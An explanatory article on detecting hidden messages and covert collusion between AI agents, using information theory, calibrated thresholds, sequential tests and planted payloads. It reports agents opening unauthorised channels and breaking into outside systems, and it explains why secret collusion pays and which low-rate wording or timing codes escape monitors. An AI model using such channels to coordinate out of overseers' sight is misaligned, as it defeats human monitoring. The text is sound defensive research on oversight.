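# Detecting hidden messages between AI systems in output that looks like noise

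## What a hidden message is and why it can look like noise

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, so that an onlooker does not suspect a message exists. Encryption makes the content unreadable to anyone without the key, but leaves it obvious that someone sent a message. The ordinary material is called the cover, and the hidden information is called the payload. The payload's size is measured in bits. One bit can distinguish between two possibilities, and ten bits can distinguish among 1,024. Steganalysis means testing a text, an image or a stream of data for a payload, usually without trying to read it.

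For a long time theorists found little to study in hidden messages. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1949 that concealment was "primarily a psychological problem", a matter of invisible inks and inattentive readers. Digital pictures and sound files gave theorists more to study, because they leave room for small alterations that nobody sees or hears. Language models have now added to this. A language model generates text by drawing each next token (a word or a piece of one) from a list of probabilities. Those probabilities describe explicitly what innocent text from that model looks like, and both senders and detectors can use them.

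### The prisoners and the warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons gave the field its standard scenario in 1983. Two accomplices in separate prison cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, partly because he hopes to slip in a forgery, but only on condition that he reads every one. He will stop any letter he cannot read, so instead of writing in cipher, the prisoners must hide the plan in letters that look like small talk.

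*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes the canonical thought experiment for covert communication, in which two prisoners exchange letters under a warden's watch. It carries over to AI with few changes. The prisoners become two agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The warden becomes a monitor, which may be a person, a program or both. The letters become chat messages, shared files, code and tool calls.

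*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) writes the payload as *m* and the receiver's reconstruction of it as *m̂*. A working channel needs the mutual information I(*m*; *m̂*), the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells you about the other, to be above zero. For a one-bit payload, a yes or a no with equal odds, the mutual information is 1 bit if the receiver always recovers it, about 0.19 bits if the receiver is right three times in four, and zero if the receiver is right half the time. The sender must also keep the visible text close to the probabilities of innocent text, so that the monitor cannot tell the difference. Most of the mathematics of detection concerns this second requirement.

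Simmons's warden had only the letters, but an AI monitor can have access to much more. Motwani and colleagues classify monitors by how much access they have. The weakest monitors only read the channels. Those with greater access also read each agent's internal state and can simulate the agent on their own machines. Active monitors can also insert messages or alter the agents' states.

Two events in 2026 made the scenario practical. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly isolated environments set up unauthorised channels between themselves and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reproduces messages from those channels that are clipped but readable, so the incident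 provides evidence about unmonitored channels but little evidence about codes. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed communication across isolated tasks among the findings of agents that the company had set to attack its own containment. Pinheiro (2026), in *When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls*, describes the result as two agents in separate virtual machines exchanging information.

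### Where a payload can sit

Sometimes the suspicious material is gibberish, a run of characters in a log that forms no words in any language. It is easy to notice but hard to interpret. It might be an encrypted message, but it might equally be a file hash, compressed data, a private shorthand or the output of a malfunctioning model.

A hidden message can also be hard to detect because the text carrying it reads naturally. The message lies in choices that a reader passes over, such as "soon" instead of "shortly". No single sentence reveals the message, because an innocent writer could have produced it. Any evidence is statistical, consisting of small shifts in how often the text uses one option over another. This evidence may accumulate over many sentences, but perfectly secure steganography produces no shifts at all.

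A payload can also sit outside the words, in the timing of an agent's actions or the frequency or order of its tool calls. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described this problem in 1973 and used the term "covert channels" for paths that were not designed for communication. A channel needs only a quantity that one system can influence and another can observe, as Pinheiro summarises the principle. Lampson also recognised that closing every such path could take too many resources, and that limiting how many bits they carry might be more practical. Because these channels lie outside the text, a transcript without timestamps or tool logs may not contain the payload a detector is looking for.

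A careful reader can miss this kind of arrangement even with the complete text. Rose and colleagues built a blackjack game in which colluding agents share information about the cards through public signals. Language models acting as judges could not tell the colluding games from the honest ones by reading transcripts unless they had first seen examples of the type of signal being used. One strong judge, Claude Sonnet, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs after seeing examples of collusion from a different task.

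### Sender, receiver and intent

In the prisoners' problem the sender and the receiver are different people, but they can also be the same model at two moments. Current models often write out a chain of thought, a stretch of working text, before they answer, and developers read this text to check what a model is doing. Encoded reasoning is working text that helps the model that wrote it but whose useful content a monitor cannot read. When two agents share a code, an investigator can look for the moment when they agreed on it, or cut the link between them and see whether their behaviour changes. Encoded reasoning involves only one model, so the natural test is to alter the text and see whether the model still reaches its answers.

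A hidden message can arise without anyone deciding to hide it. Motwani and colleagues show this by comparing rewards. Suppose two agents earn 10 points for honest work and 15 for colluding, but lose 20 if a monitor notices the collusion. Honest agents finish with 10, open colluders with −5 and secret colluders with 15. Secret collusion scores highest whenever collusion helps with the task and only detected collusion is penalised. The paper also ranks open collusion last, but that doesn't follow from these two assumptions alone. It also requires the penalty to exceed the gain from colluding, as it does in this example. A training process that reinforces whatever scores well will favour secret collusion if the agents ever happen upon it, whether or not they intend to deceive.

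Unauthorised communication has occurred in OpenAI's systems without anyone asking for it. The company believes this began as generalisation from multi-agent training, in which models legitimately learn to work together and pass messages. This is OpenAI's interpretation of its own records, and an experiment showing that the behaviour disappears when the training is removed would be stronger evidence.

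Most test cases, though, come from agents instructed to collude, because the researcher then knows which runs involve collusion. Rose and colleagues compared instructed collusion with emergent collusion, which arises without instructions, in environments that other groups had built. In one of those environments, agents put their coordination into words anywhere in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The other 227 did not necessarily involve hidden messages, because agents can arrive at the same harmful policy without communicating, as two shops can keep prices high by watching each other's prices. Detectors fitted to the instructed cases carried over only partly to the emergent ones, which is a reason for caution about any detection rate measured on instructed cases alone.

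A code that arises as a by-product of training may be less well hidden than a deliberate one if training involved no monitor, but it may be better hidden if training penalised the agents whenever a monitor noticed something.

### Entropy and relative entropy

To say how much a suspect text differs from an innocent one, a detector needs a unit. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a source, in bits per symbol. If the source produces symbol *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

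H = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because its flips give no information. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time has an entropy of 0.9928 bits, so it is almost as unpredictable as a fair coin.

Entropy describes one source on its own. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution, *P*, differs from another, *Q*:

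D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Logarithms to base 2 give it in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, compared with a fair one, the divergence is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5), or about 0.005 nats (0.007 bits) per flip.

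If a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 55% of the time, each head multiplies the odds that it is loaded by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and each tail multiplies them by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of this multiplier when the coin is loaded, so it measures how much evidence a flip provides on average. A typical run of 100 flips, with 55 heads, multiplies the odds by only 1.65, while a run of 1,000 flips with 550 heads multiplies them by about 150.

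| Chance of heads | Entropy (bits per flip) | Relative entropy from a fair coin (bits per flip) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |

For small biases, relative entropy grows with the square of the bias, so going from a 5-point bias to a 10-point bias multiplies it by four. This makes detection harder, because a sender who halves the disturbance to the cover leaves a quarter of the evidence per symbol.

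Two sources can have the same entropy even when the relative entropy between them is high. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time both have an entropy of 0.469 bits per flip. Yet the relative entropy between them is about 2.5 bits per flip, and a few flips will usually tell them apart. Matching the entropy of ordinary text is therefore fairly weak evidence that a suspect text is ordinary. Entropy calculated from counts of single symbols also misses patterns in their order. A coin that always alternates between heads and tails scores a full bit per flip because half its flips are heads, although anyone can predict the next one. Block and conditional entropy can detect this pattern because they take neighbouring symbols into account.

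### Why a compressed or encrypted message looks random

Compression works by removing predictability. Suppose an agent reports one of four statuses: "fine" half the time, "waiting" a quarter of the time, and "retrying" and "failed" an eighth of the time each. The entropy of this source is 1.75 bits per report. A simple scheme labels the four statuses 00, 01, 10 and 11, which uses 2 bits per report. Because "fine" is so common, only 31% of the digits are ones, so anyone counting digits would see that the stream is not random.

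Now give the common status a short label and the rare ones long labels: 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average length falls to 1.75 bits, equal to the entropy, and no scheme that preserves the message can do better on average. The digits now behave exactly like flips of a fair coin. Half of them are ones, and the digits so far give no help in guessing the next. This holds for any perfect compressor. If its output still leaned towards zeros, or repeated itself in some way, a second compressor could exploit the pattern to shorten the output further, and the first would not have been perfect. (Real compressors fall somewhat short of this and tend to leave traces such as file headers.)

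Encryption also makes a message look random. In the simplest cipher, the one-time pad, sender and receiver share a secret list of fair coin flips, and the sender reverses each bit of the message wherever the list shows heads. Even if the message is 90% zeros, the result is about half zeros and half ones, because each bit had an even chance of being reversed, whatever its value. Everyday ciphers generate a long list from a short key, and if the cipher is good, nobody without the key can distinguish the output from random bits using a feasible amount of computing power.

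So a test that finds no order in a string has not cleared it. Pure noise and an encrypted plan give the same result.

Looking random disguises a message only where randomness is normal. An encrypted paragraph in the middle of a status report would pass tests for randomness, but a monitor would notice it immediately. The same characters would attract no attention in a field that ordinarily holds a hash or a session identifier. The risk of detection depends on the relative entropy between the suspect material and the ordinary material in the same place, so a detector first needs a baseline, which is a record or model of innocent output.

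The coin example also applies to fluent text. Suppose a writer choosing between two synonyms normally takes the first 55% of the time. If encrypted bits drive the choice instead, the split becomes 50–50. The relative entropy between the new habit and the old is again about 0.005 nats per choice, but this time the hidden message shows up as writing that is slightly too random.

### How this differs from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

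Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) also have to pick a message out of noise, so their methods are obvious ones to borrow. Harp, Ackermann and colleagues (2012) point out in *A New Class of SETI Beacons That Contain Information* that a maximally compressed radio signal looks like Gaussian white noise, in which each sample is unrelated to the last. Natural radio sources look the same, because the radiation from a distant object is the sum of a great many independent emitters. A maximally compressed alien broadcast would therefore be indistinguishable from the natural background.

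SETI researchers get around this by assuming that a civilisation sending a signal wants to be noticed and will add redundancy, meaning repetition or structure beyond what the information requires. The extreme case is a pure sine wave, which stands out sharply from the background but carries only one bit of information, that somebody is there. Harp and colleagues propose a compromise in which the transmitter sends two or more copies of an information-rich signal with a delay between them. A receiver who compares the incoming stream with a shifted version of itself will find the match without understanding the content, using about twice as much computation as a sine-wave search.

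A SETI search looks for redundancy that a helpful sender added on purpose. The main difference in a search for hidden messages between AI systems is that the sender wants to stay hidden and has no reason to add any. The intended receiver already has the key or knows the code, and every repetition would give the monitor evidence. The search therefore has to rely on redundancy that the sender failed to remove, or on some disturbance to the cover.

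SETI researchers make the same assumption. Thousands of times a day, observers at the SETI Institute see interesting signals that never recur, and they don't believe a signal unless it persists. Harp and colleagues describe one pulse, more than 300 standard deviations above the noise, that seemed to come from the direction of a potentially habitable star. The team looked for it for two more weeks, did not find it again, and gave up on it. That rule is sensible when the sender wants to be noticed, but it would miss an instruction that agents need to pass only once.

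Detecting hidden messages between AI systems is easier in some ways than detecting signals from other stars. Harp and colleagues note that a signal needs less redundancy when the searcher already knows or can guess part of it. An AI developer knows which model wrote the text, what task it had, and what thousands of runs of the same task look like without hidden messages. The developer can also rerun the agents with the channel open and with it closed, while an astronomer cannot run a comparable experiment on the source of a signal.

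## Setting up a test with records, a baseline and a false-alarm limit

A developer who wants to compare suspect runs with innocent ones needs records that preserve any payload. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) lists three things to record for each agent in each round: its text, its tool calls and the timing. If agents carry memory between sessions, their notes and shared files belong in the record too. Agents can spread a payload over several sessions, so each agent needs a stable identifier that lets the detector join its records.

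A log that strips extra spaces, rounds timestamps or leaves out failed tool calls may delete a hidden message. The log should also keep the prompt, the sampling settings and the exact model version, because the detector needs them to estimate what ordinary output would have looked like.

A company that runs all the agents can collect all of this. Ghanem is concerned with a harder case, in which agents from different organisations meet on shared infrastructure. In one example, competing suppliers send agents to bid on a procurement platform, and some of the agents secretly agree who will win each round. The agreement takes only one to three bits per round, and the platform's operator sees nothing but well-formed bids. Access typically divides like this:

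| Record | Firm that runs the agent | Platform | Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and bids on the platform | Its own, and any it receives | All | Their own, and any they receive |
| Calls to the platform's tools, with times | Its own agent's | All | No |
| Calls to outside tools | Its own agent's | No | No |
| Private prompts and memory | Its own agent's | No | No |
| The model's internal activity | Only if it runs the model itself | No | No |

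The platform is usually best placed to run the test because only it can compare every agent's bids, but it has to rely on the agents' behaviour alone.

### Choosing a baseline

The null hypothesis is that the agents' output has the same distribution as output with no hidden message. The alternative is that a hidden message has shifted that distribution. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the output differs from the baseline, so the result depends on how well the baseline represents innocent output.

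The most direct baseline is a set of control runs in which the agents do the same task but have no reason to coordinate. The models, the tools, the length of the task and everything else should stay the same. Otherwise, the test may flag another difference between the runs as a hidden message.

In experiments from *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, adding a private channel between otherwise benign agents could itself increase collusion. Control runs with a private channel may therefore include some collusion, while those without one differ from the suspect runs in more than the hidden message. It seems best to do both kinds of control run and check whether their results agree.

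A detector can also use a model of normal text. If the suspect agent is a known language model and the log holds its prompt, the detector can run the same model and compute the probability of each token. This gives a much finer baseline than a few hundred control runs. But if the detector runs a different model or is missing part of the prompt, innocent text will look odd.

*Colosseum* offers a baseline that doesn't depend on text. It gives agents tasks with an explicit cooperative objective and measures how far their actions fall short of it. Ghanem points out that this works well when collusion visibly distorts the outcome, but less well when a low-rate channel leaves the outcome mostly unchanged.

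Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) object in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the approach is circular for reasoning text. To collect a sample of benign reasoning, someone must first decide which reasoning is free of hidden content, but that is what the test is supposed to determine. They add that normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training procedures, so one model's baseline may not suit another. Odd wording isn't proof of hidden content either, since it can be a harmless by-product of training.

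I think this objection is right about codes that a model picked up in training. A model that has learned to use certain odd words as a private shorthand will probably use them in the control runs too, so they will be part of the baseline and the test will find nothing unusual. A baseline taken from the model before that training would expose the shorthand, but also every harmless change of style that the training caused.

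The objection is weaker for messages between agents, because the investigator can remove the partner or the reason to coordinate. A code that agents use only when they have something to arrange will then be missing from the control runs. Anwar and colleagues themselves see a use for quick statistical tests as a first screen, before a closer check with their own measure, the steganographic gap. That measure compares how much a text helps its intended reader with how much it helps a comparable outsider.

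Any collection of "confirmed innocent" cases has a milder version of this problem. In *ConformalGuard*, a study of phishing filters, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) note that such cases are events that a filter cleared, an analyst reviewed or a customer confirmed, and that each route biases the sample. If an earlier filter missed a code, some of the coded exchanges are now labelled innocent.

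### Setting the threshold

Most tests give each exchange a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent exchanges that the test flags. The detection rate is the share of exchanges with hidden messages that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of those exchanges that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the detection rate.

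Researchers often summarise a test by its AUROC, the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random innocent one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how an alarm will perform. If 8% of innocent exchanges score above every real case and the other 92% score below every real case, the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags only 5% of innocent exchanges is higher than every real case's score, so the test catches none of them.

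Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity) to predict whether an agent that had just read a malicious instruction would carry it out. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 real cases. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20% on new data. Catching none of 38 is a bad result, even though Gao had decided in advance that the test needed 40 real cases.

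Conformal calibration is a way to set the threshold from control runs without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. Suppose there are *n* control runs and a new exchange scores *s*. Its conformal p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of control runs scoring *s* or higher) / (*n* + 1).

The test flags the exchange if *p* is at most α, the chosen false-positive limit. With 999 control runs and a limit of 1%, it flags an exchange if no more than nine control runs scored at least as high. The threshold is therefore at about the 99th percentile of the control scores.

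If the new exchange is innocent and comes from the same source as the control runs, it is equally likely to land at any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. Ties can only lower this false-alarm rate. The condition that the new exchange and the control runs are interchangeable is called exchangeability.

The guarantee applies only to innocent exchanges and does not cover the detection rate. Bista and colleagues calibrated three phishing detectors on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a false-positive limit of 1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, an ordinary threshold gave 4% false positives. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8%, but the detection rate fell from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, the detection rate fell from 89% to 56%, because the model gave only ten distinct scores across the whole collection, and the nearest threshold that met the limit was much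 stricter than necessary. The same problem is likely when a language model is asked to rate how suspicious a transcript looks. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of failures by AI agents, had a similar problem. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it never raised an alert in 25 of its 48 test runs.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of control runs, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger version that holds for all but a small share δ of such sets, at the price of a stricter threshold and usually more control runs. Gao gives the minimum number. If the threshold is the highest of *m* independent control scores, the chance that all *m* fall below the level the detector needs is (1 − α)^*m*. Keeping this at or below δ requires

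*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Certifying a 5% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence requires 59 control runs. A 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. The runs must be independent, so fifty messages from one run don't count as fifty runs. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent innocent cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit, and the system set no threshold.

### When the calibration stops holding

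Exchangeability fails when innocent behaviour changes after calibration. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual causes, including new kinds of prompt, new users, changed tools and model updates. A fixed baseline may never be adequate for groups of agents that learn while they operate.

Bista and colleagues show that if the old and new distributions of innocent exchanges differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any event, the false-positive rate can rise to at most α + ε. The same shift is much worse for strict limits. If ε is one percentage point, the rate can reach at most 6% under a 5% limit, but under a 0.1% limit it can reach 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

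The scoring program can change too, especially if it is a language model accessed through another company's interface. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new version after any update and scoring a fresh set of innocent cases before using the detector again.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects unannounced updates by having the current scoring model rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Because the items never change, any shift in their scores must come from a change in the scoring model. This method caught an unannounced switch between two versions of Gemini in all 60 runs. The same method could be used for a detector of hidden messages, with a fixed set of old transcripts as the items. Detecting changes in the agents would still require new control runs, because the old transcripts were produced before those changes.

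Calibrating on innocent runs also can't keep the detection rate from falling. Rose and colleagues cite later work on their benchmark which found that, when agents knew about the monitoring, the share of colluding runs caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply, even though probes still ranked colluding runs above honest ones fairly well.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a million exchanges include 100 with hidden messages, and the detection rate is 95%. The test catches 95 of them. It also flags some of the 999,900 innocent exchanges, and the number depends on the false-positive rate:

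| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

Working in odds gives the same answer. Before the test, the odds that an exchange contains a message are about 1 to 10,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. That ratio is 95 in the first row, so the odds rise to only about 1 to 105.

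In this example, lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than improving the detection rate. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 false alarms, while perfect detection would add only five real ones. Detection rates are therefore most informative at a low, stated false-positive rate, and Ghanem proposes 1% and 0.1%. For traffic like that in the example, even 0.1% leaves eleven alarms to check for each real one. Certifying a rate of 0.01% by Gao's formula would take about 30,000 independent control runs.

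Nobody knows the true share of exchanges that contain hidden messages, so 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. If the share were 1 in 100, about half the alarms at a 1% false-positive rate would be real.

### Looking again every day

A monitor usually tests an exchange more than once, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If it checks the same pair of agents every day with a false-positive rate of 1%, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or 97%. The chance also grows with repeated looks within a single task. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per look grows to 40% over ten looks and 64% over twenty.

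Accumulating the data doesn't solve this. If the monitor checks a running total every day against a fixed limit meant for a single test, a total that wanders at random will cross that limit by chance, given enough time. Li tried a common version of this practice, repeating a standard test at the 5% level on a rolling window whenever a new observation arrived. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

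If the number of looks is known in advance, the monitor can divide its limit by that number. For open-ended monitoring, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a better method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. After each observation *x*, the monitor updates it:

new ratio = old ratio × *p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*).

Here *p*₀ is the probability of the observation if the agents are innocent and *p*₁ is its probability if they are using the code, both given everything seen before it. The monitor raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 1/α. It can also clear the agents if the ratio falls to β, the accepted miss rate. If the monitor then resets the ratio to 1, it begins a new test with a new chance of a false alarm.

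The coin that lands heads 55% of the time shows why this works. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the coin is loaded. If the coin is fair, the multipliers of 1.1 for a head and 0.9 for a tail average exactly 1, so no stopping rule gives the gambler an expected profit. If the gambler planned to stop at £100 and had more than a 1% chance of getting there, the expected final amount would be more than £1, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of reaching £100 is at most 1%, however long the game goes on. This is Ville's inequality, and it lets the monitor check the ratio after every observation without exceeding its false-alarm limit.

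Rose and colleagues point out that such a test generally takes longer to confirm collusion than one with a length fixed in advance. With the loaded coin, the ratio takes about 920 flips to reach 100 at its average rate of growth. Making the false-alarm limit ten times stricter, at 0.1%, raises the threshold to 1,000, which takes about 1,380 flips, only about 50% more.

A real monitor has no access to the code, so it can't calculate *p*₁. It can still use any multiplier that averages at most 1 when the agents are innocent, and the same inequality applies. Statisticians call the resulting running total an e-process. Rose and colleagues describe a way to turn p-values into multipliers, a simple case of which is 1/(2√*p*). A day with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, a day with 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a day with 1 halves it. Three days in a row at 0.01 raise the total from 1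 to 125, which is enough for an alarm at the 1% limit. Each p-value has to be valid given the earlier days, so the monitor should use fresh control runs where it can, because reusing one set would make the p-values depend on each other.

The monitor can't choose the code after seeing which one best fits the data, because then the multipliers no longer average 1. A wrong *p*₀ causes a similar problem, because if innocent agents behave even slightly differently from the baseline, the total may grow steadily until it raises a false alarm.

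### Planting test messages

Control runs measure false positives, but measuring misses requires exchanges known to contain a message. SETI researchers have the same problem because nobody has ever received a confirmed alien signal, so they add artificial signals to their data and count how many their search detects.

Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, describe 3,000 test signals, which they call "birdies". They added them before the stage that removes radio interference, because that filter could also remove a real signal. While developing the filters, they kept the share of birdie data lost this way below about 10%. They then checked whether each birdie ranked high enough for a person to examine it. For each type of birdie, the system found at least 80% of those above some power level.

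Such tests can reveal serious faults. Margot (2026) reports in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* that one pipeline recovered 94% of 10,000 artificial signals. A simulation of another widely used pipeline, which averages its data more heavily, recovered between 6% and 25%, depending on how fast the signals drifted in frequency. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) recounts a case in which a program's threshold was set to 10 times the noise but was actually 33 times the noise, making the search less than a third as sensitive as the setting implied.

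For AI agents, the equivalent is to insert known payloads into ordinary exchanges and send them through the whole process, including the logging, the filters and the human reviewers. The payloads should range from large to very small, since a single detection rate doesn't show how quickly performance falls as payloads shrink. Some should be hidden in the wording, some in the timing and some in the tool calls. The planted codes must differ from those used to build the detector, a rule Ghanem also adopts. The number of planted payloads limits how precisely the test can measure the detection rate. If a detector catches 95 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

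Tests with planted messages only measure how well the detector finds messages like them. Anderson and colleagues made artificial test signals, called birdies, for continuous signals but not for pulsed ones, and they say it is hard to know how well their system finds pulses. Similarly, a detector that finds most planted codes may find fewer of the codes that emerge in training.

The miss rate also determines how much a search that finds nothing can tell us. Margot gives a formula for the largest share of sources that could be transmitting when *n* independent observations have found none:

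upper limit = [1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*)] / (η*D*).

*C* is the confidence level, η is the detection rate and *D* is the fraction of time a source transmits. At 95% confidence, with a perfect detector and constant transmission, the limit is close to 3/*n*. If a monitor examines one session from each of 10,000 pairs of agents and finds no hidden messages, at most about 0.03% of pairs are using a code. If the detector catches only one message in ten, the limit rises to 0.3%. If the pairs also use their code in only one session in ten, it rises to 3%, or 300 pairs.

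## Measuring order with entropy and compression

A detector that uses a threshold must first give each output a score. When suspect output looks like noise, the obvious scores measure how predictable it is, either by estimating its entropy or by measuring how much a compressor can shrink it.

Four strings of one million bytes (eight million bits) each serve as examples. The first alternates between 0 and 1. The second records fair coin flips. The third is English prose in lower-case letters and spaces, at eight bits per character, and the fourth is the same prose encrypted with a good cipher.

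| String | Entropy of one bit (maximum 1) | Entropy of a bit, given the one before (maximum 1) | Entropy of an eight-bit block (maximum 8) | Size after gzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0.1% |
| Coin flips | 1 | 1 | 8 | 100% |
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 4.1 | about a third |
| Encrypted English | 1 | 1 | 8 | 100% |

The entropies for English follow from ordinary letter frequencies. For the compressed size, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that gzip, a standard compression program, cut a large sample of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size and left random data at 100%.

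Single-symbol entropy doesn't depend on the order of the symbols, so the alternating string has the same entropy as the coin flips. English has nearly the same entropy because about 45% of the bits that encode its letters and spaces are ones.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*:

H(*X*|*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ *p*(*x*|*y*).

In the alternating string each bit reveals the next, so the conditional entropy is zero. Block entropy applies the usual formula to runs of *L* symbols:

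H(*L*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*),

where the sum covers every possible block *s* of length *L*. The difference H(*L*) − H(*L* − 1) is the conditional entropy of a symbol given the *L* − 1 symbols before it. As *L* grows, this difference falls towards the entropy rate, the uncertainty per symbol that no amount of pattern-finding can remove. A pair of bits taken from a random place in the alternating string is 01 or 10 with equal odds, so H(2) is 1 bit, the same as H(1). For coin flips, H(2) is 2 bits. (The blocks in the table start at every eighth bit, so in the alternating string they are all identical.)

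The coin flips and the encrypted text match in every column. Longer blocks or a better compressor wouldn't separate them, because a good cipher's output looks like coin flips to anyone without the key.

Compressed text gets almost the same scores as encrypted data, but real compressors leave detectable patterns in their output. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021) trained a neural network that distinguished compressed from encrypted 512-byte fragments with 86% accuracy, and with up to 94% for zip and gzip data. This can help an investigator who finds an unexplained block of data, though both kinds of file are common in innocent traffic.

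### Short blocks and short samples

English shows no order in blocks of one or two bits and a great deal in blocks of eight. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) explains that any regularity an observer misses appears in the estimate as extra randomness. *Using Information Theory Approach to Randomness Testing* (Ryabko and Monarev) constructs "two-faced processes", in which all blocks up to a chosen length are equally likely but longer blocks are far from equally likely. In a simple example, each bit repeats the previous bit only one time in five. Zeros and ones are equally common, so the single-bit entropy is 1, but the entropy rate is only 0.72. For any block length fixed in advance, a more elaborate process of this kind can look random at that length.

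Very long blocks cause the opposite error, because the sample contains too few of them. A million coin flips make 50,000 blocks of 20 bits. Even if every block is different, the measured entropy cannot exceed log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits per block, so the flips appear 22% predictable.

Short samples push the estimate down even for single symbols. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives the approximate bias as

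−(*K* − 1) / (2*N*) nats,

where *K* is the number of possible symbols and *N* is the number observed. For 1,000 truly random bytes, *K* is 256 and the bias is −0.13 nats, or −0.18 bits, so they measure about 7.8 bits per byte instead of 8. A random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits measures about 3.6 bits per digit on average, when the true figure is 4. Adding (*K* − 1)/(2*N*) back, known as the Miller–Madow correction, removes most of the bias when *N* is well above *K*. It is usually safer to measure many random strings of the same length and compare the suspect string with those.

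### Compression as a significance test

A compressor can give an exact limit on false alarms, however short the string. The compressor must be prefix-free, meaning that none of its outputs is the beginning of another. The lengths of its outputs then obey Kraft's inequality:

Σ 2^(−length) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers all 2^*n* possible inputs of *n* bits. An input that shrinks by *k* bits or more contributes at least 2^(−(*n*−*k*)) to this sum, so at most 2^(*n*−*k*) inputs can shrink that far. Fair coin flips produce every input with the same probability, 2^(−*n*). The chance that they produce one of these inputs is therefore at most 2^(−*k*).

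A random file has at most a 1 in 128 chance of shrinking by 7 bits, and at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of shrinking by 20 bits. Ryabko and Monarev also cover compressors that only guarantee a different output for each input of a given length, for which these limits double. Since computer files come in whole bytes, they classify a file as non-random if it shrinks by even one byte, which misclassifies at most 1 random file in 128.

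The detector has to choose the compressor before looking at the string. Trying eight compressors and keeping the best result multiplies the false-alarm limit by eight, which cancels three bits of the saving. Trying different ways to rearrange the string before compressing it raises the limit in the same way.

Kraft's inequality also lets a monitor use compression for repeated checks. If the strings come from fair coin flips, 2 raised to the number of bits saved averages at most 1, so it is a valid multiplier for the running total described earlier. The monitor can add up the savings and losses from successive strings and raise an alarm at the 1% limit once the total saving reaches 6.7 bits.

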